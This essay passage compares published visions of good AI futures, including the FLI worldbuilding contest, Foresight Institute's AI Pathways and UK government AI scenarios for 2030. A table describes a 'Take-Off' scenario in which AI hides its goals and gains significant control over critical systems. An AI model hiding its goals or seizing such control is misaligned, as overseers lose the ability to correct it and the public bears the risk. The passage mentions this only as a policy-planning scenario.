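The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest drew hundreds of entries, eight of which won prizes (Jones, 2022, *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*). CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that a team from two Cambridge research centres came second. In *Peace Through Prophecy*, another winning entry, governments make better decisions with the help of prediction markets. *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* describes a Kenyan team's world, in which "digital nations" have replaced today's political divisions, and a comic about a society that chooses its government by lot and uses AI to talk to animals.

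People can produce dates, numbers and descriptions of ordinary days for a good future when asked, but they can more easily avoid explaining how that future would come about. The organisers assumed peace in 2045 because they wanted entrants to work out how the world could avoid wars and upheavals in power as AGI arrived. But a full timeline contains nearly fifty events, and an entrant could write "the great powers sign a treaty" and move on. The *AI 2040* team spent much of a year working out how such a treaty could survive. The basic rules also didn't require entrants to say what would show that the world was going off course.

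The Foresight Institute's AI Pathways, published in August 2025, describes two optimistic futures up to 2035. In one, people build powerful "tool AI" that stays under human control and speeds up science without replacing them. The other follows d/acc, an approach that favours decentralised, democratic and defensive technology. *Two new AI futures mapped out* explains that each future has a timeline, a list of tensions and the conditions that would make it possible.

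The institute also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about important milestones. Outsiders can estimate whether a milestone will happen, and anyone can later check whether it did. Few hopeful visions give readers such a way to recognise failure. Beatrice Erkers, who runs the programme behind the project, has also discussed the trade-offs between safety and speed on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, which shows that supporters of these futures can acknowledge their downsides.

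### Official scenarios

Governments write scenarios to test whether their policies would work in several possible futures. The British government's first set on AI dates from 2023. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts for *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which describes five futures, with names such as "AI 'Wild West'" and "AI Disappoints". The office deliberately included no largely favourable future. The scenarios had to assume no new British policy so that officials could test policies against them, and most of the experts thought that things wouldn't go well without new policy.

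The office then asked members of the public about the scenarios. Participants found the risks tangible and easy to imagine, and the opportunities harder to grasp and value. This is rare direct evidence for the complaint that risks are easier to picture than benefits. But the authors had removed the best possibilities from the five scenarios, which may have produced some of the difference.

The new set, in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), came out in June 2026. It scores each of five futures from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties and describes them all under the same headings. For better balance, the authors added a hopeful scenario called "Augmented Growth", which makes an interesting comparison with "Take-Off", the most dangerous one:

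| | Augmented Growth | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do by 2030 | matches an average person at most mental tasks | beats experts at nearly all of them |
| Control | AI mostly acts as people intend | AI hides its goals and has significant control over critical systems |
| Jobs | people still oversee most tasks, and unemployment is stable | AI displaces workers on a large scale |
| Relations between countries | allies share safety standards, which some countries may be evading | an arms race pushes safety aside |

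When the same authors describe both futures under the same headings, the hopeful one gets about as much detail as the frightening one. Other sets of scenarios are also meant to cover a wide range. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four scenarios for the speed of AI progress, and *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) has five scenarios, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion.

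The ban on inventing new British policy makes the hopeful scenario harder to write than the dangerous one. An arms race can begin without such policy, but a good future may need new taxes, laws and public services. In Augmented Growth, countries cooperate because frightening accidents pushed them to, and people keep their jobs partly because there aren't enough chips to replace them. The authors warn that the safety and the jobs may not last beyond 2030.

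The benefits in Augmented Growth are also modest. The economy could become as much as a third larger over the 2030s, or grow about 2.9% a year, while *AI 2040* forecasts that world output will grow about 200-fold in the same decade. Officials can use the smaller figure to plan a budget, but it doesn't help them prepare for the future that most singularity enthusiasts describe.

In its earlier report, the office recommended backcasting, in which a government decides what future it wants and works backwards to a plan for reaching it. A government that published its plan would have to name the taxes and laws that the scenarios leave out, and the people who would pay for them.
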